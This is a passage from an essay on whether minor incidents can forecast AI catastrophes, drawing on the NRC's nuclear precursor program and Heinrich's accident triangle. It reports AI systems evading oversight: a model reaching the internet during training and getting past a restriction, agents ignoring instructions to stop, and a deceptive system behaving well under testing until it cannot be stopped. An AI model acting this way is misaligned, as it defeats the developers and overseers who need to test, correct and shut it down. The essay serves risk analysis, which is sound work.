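The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has very few disasters to study, so it calculates how close smaller events came to one. It established its precursor program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC says it did so in response to a 1978 review of its risk assessments. The program's main purpose was to estimate the combined risk from all operating plants, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

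For each event, staff estimate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. If they find only that some equipment was broken or unavailable, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC generally counts an event or condition as a precursor if this probability or increase is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

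In a simplified example, a plant loses its outside power supply. Core damage would then require the failure of two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump, with a 1 in 50 chance. If these failures are independent, the event scores 1 in 500,000. If one of the generators was already broken, it scores 1 in 5,000. The public might notice no difference between the two events, but the second is 100 times as likely to lead to core damage.

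In 2024 the program reviewed 165 event reports from plants (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Staff screened out 141 and analyzed the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding. Eight of the ten were equipment problems rather than events that disrupted a reactor. At the Catawba plant, for example, a faulty controller for a ventilation fan in a generator room had increased the risk for 274 days. The AI Incident Database would probably not accept an equivalent fault in an AI system as an incident.

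The scores also show that a simple count can be very misleading. Hunter found that two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk of those two was nearly 70 times the average of the other 72.

The program needs a large supply of mostly harmless reports. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, staff evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 passed the one-in-a-million threshold. Three scored above one in ten, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. If plants had reported only events that hurt someone, the NRC would have had far fewer events to evaluate.

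AI researchers can't simply copy this method, because each score depends on a model of what could have happened next. Nuclear engineers know which safety systems prevent a power cut from causing core damage, and they test those systems regularly. Nobody has comparable data for the OpenAI model that reached the internet during training in September 2026. An analyst would have to estimate the chance that it would have copied itself, obtained money or computing power, and prevented anyone from shutting it down. Two reasonable experts' estimates might differ by a factor of thousands.

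The method is more promising for narrower systems. An engineer could score each crossing the delivery robot missed by estimating how likely a pedestrian was to be there and how likely the robot was to hit one. For AI more broadly, Sidhu and colleagues mention an early experiment by Mylius, who used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. These diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident could show which safeguards matter, but someone would still have to supply the probabilities.

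### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

The belief that minor accidents help predict serious ones is often traced to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers often drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would proportionally reduce the serious injuries at the top.

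Critics dispute both the ratio and the conclusion. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio in every industry. Minor and major accidents can also have different causes, so preventing minor ones does not necessarily prevent major ones. In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower, leading to an explosion that killed 15 workers. The company had seen its improving rates of personal injury, which covered accidents such as slips and cuts, as evidence of good safety.

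Heinrich's idea works better for accidents that share a cause. An incident in which a robot misses an empty crossing is a good guide to one in which a robot breaks someone's wrist, because the same flaw causes both. The oil and gas industry gives special attention to events that could have been much worse, and IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) includes companies' accounts of these "high potential" events.

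A forecaster shouldn't treat every AI incident as a small version of a catastrophe. Deepfake scams are the largest category in the AI Incident Database's recent roundups, but halving them would probably do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. An agent that ignores an instruction to stop is more relevant to that risk, even if it only deletes some emails. To tell the two kinds of incident apart, the forecaster needs to know their causes, which outsiders often can't find out.

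### A catastrophe without useful warnings

The cause of a catastrophe may also produce no smaller events. Yampolskiy argued that engineers would not get to learn from the failure of a superintelligence. A very capable system might recognize when people were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it. If so, people would catch only the models that were bad at hiding their misbehavior, and the number of recorded incidents might fall as the danger grew.

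An AI system could also change suddenly without deception. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyzes mathematically how small random fluctuations near a threshold could push an AI system into a very different state and cause extreme damage. Observations from well below the threshold might reveal little about what would happen above it. The paper acknowledges a lack of empirical data on AI risk, so it is unclear how far its model applies to real systems.

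A long record without catastrophes gives only limited reassurance. If people have used a system *n* times without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the chance of one per use at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After ten billion uses, the limit would be three in ten billion, which still allows for an average of three catastrophes in the next ten billion uses. The rule also assumes that future models and users will resemble past ones.

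The objection doesn't apply equally to every kind of catastrophe. Someone using AI to help build a biological weapon might need many attempts, and a developer could detect some of them. Complex systems may also fail through combinations of smaller problems. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, the view that severe accidents in such systems are inevitable over time. If an AI catastrophe happened this way, people might see the individual problems beforehand, though each could look unimportant on its own.

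Even deceptive models may provide warnings while they are still fairly bad at deception. Models in 2026 can get around some of their developers' restrictions, and developers have caught at least some of them doing so, though later models may not be as easy to catch. When OpenAI's model got past a restriction in September, a safeguard failed. Such a failure is worth investigating even if no harm follows, as a broken backup generator at a nuclear plant would be.

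If a catastrophe had no informative precursors, Yampolskiy's sixteen failures would be no more useful for forecasting it than the AI Incident Database's 1,800 harms, so the move from failures to harms would not have made it harder to predict. Researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments that measure dangerous abilities directly, such as whether a model can tell when someone is watching it.
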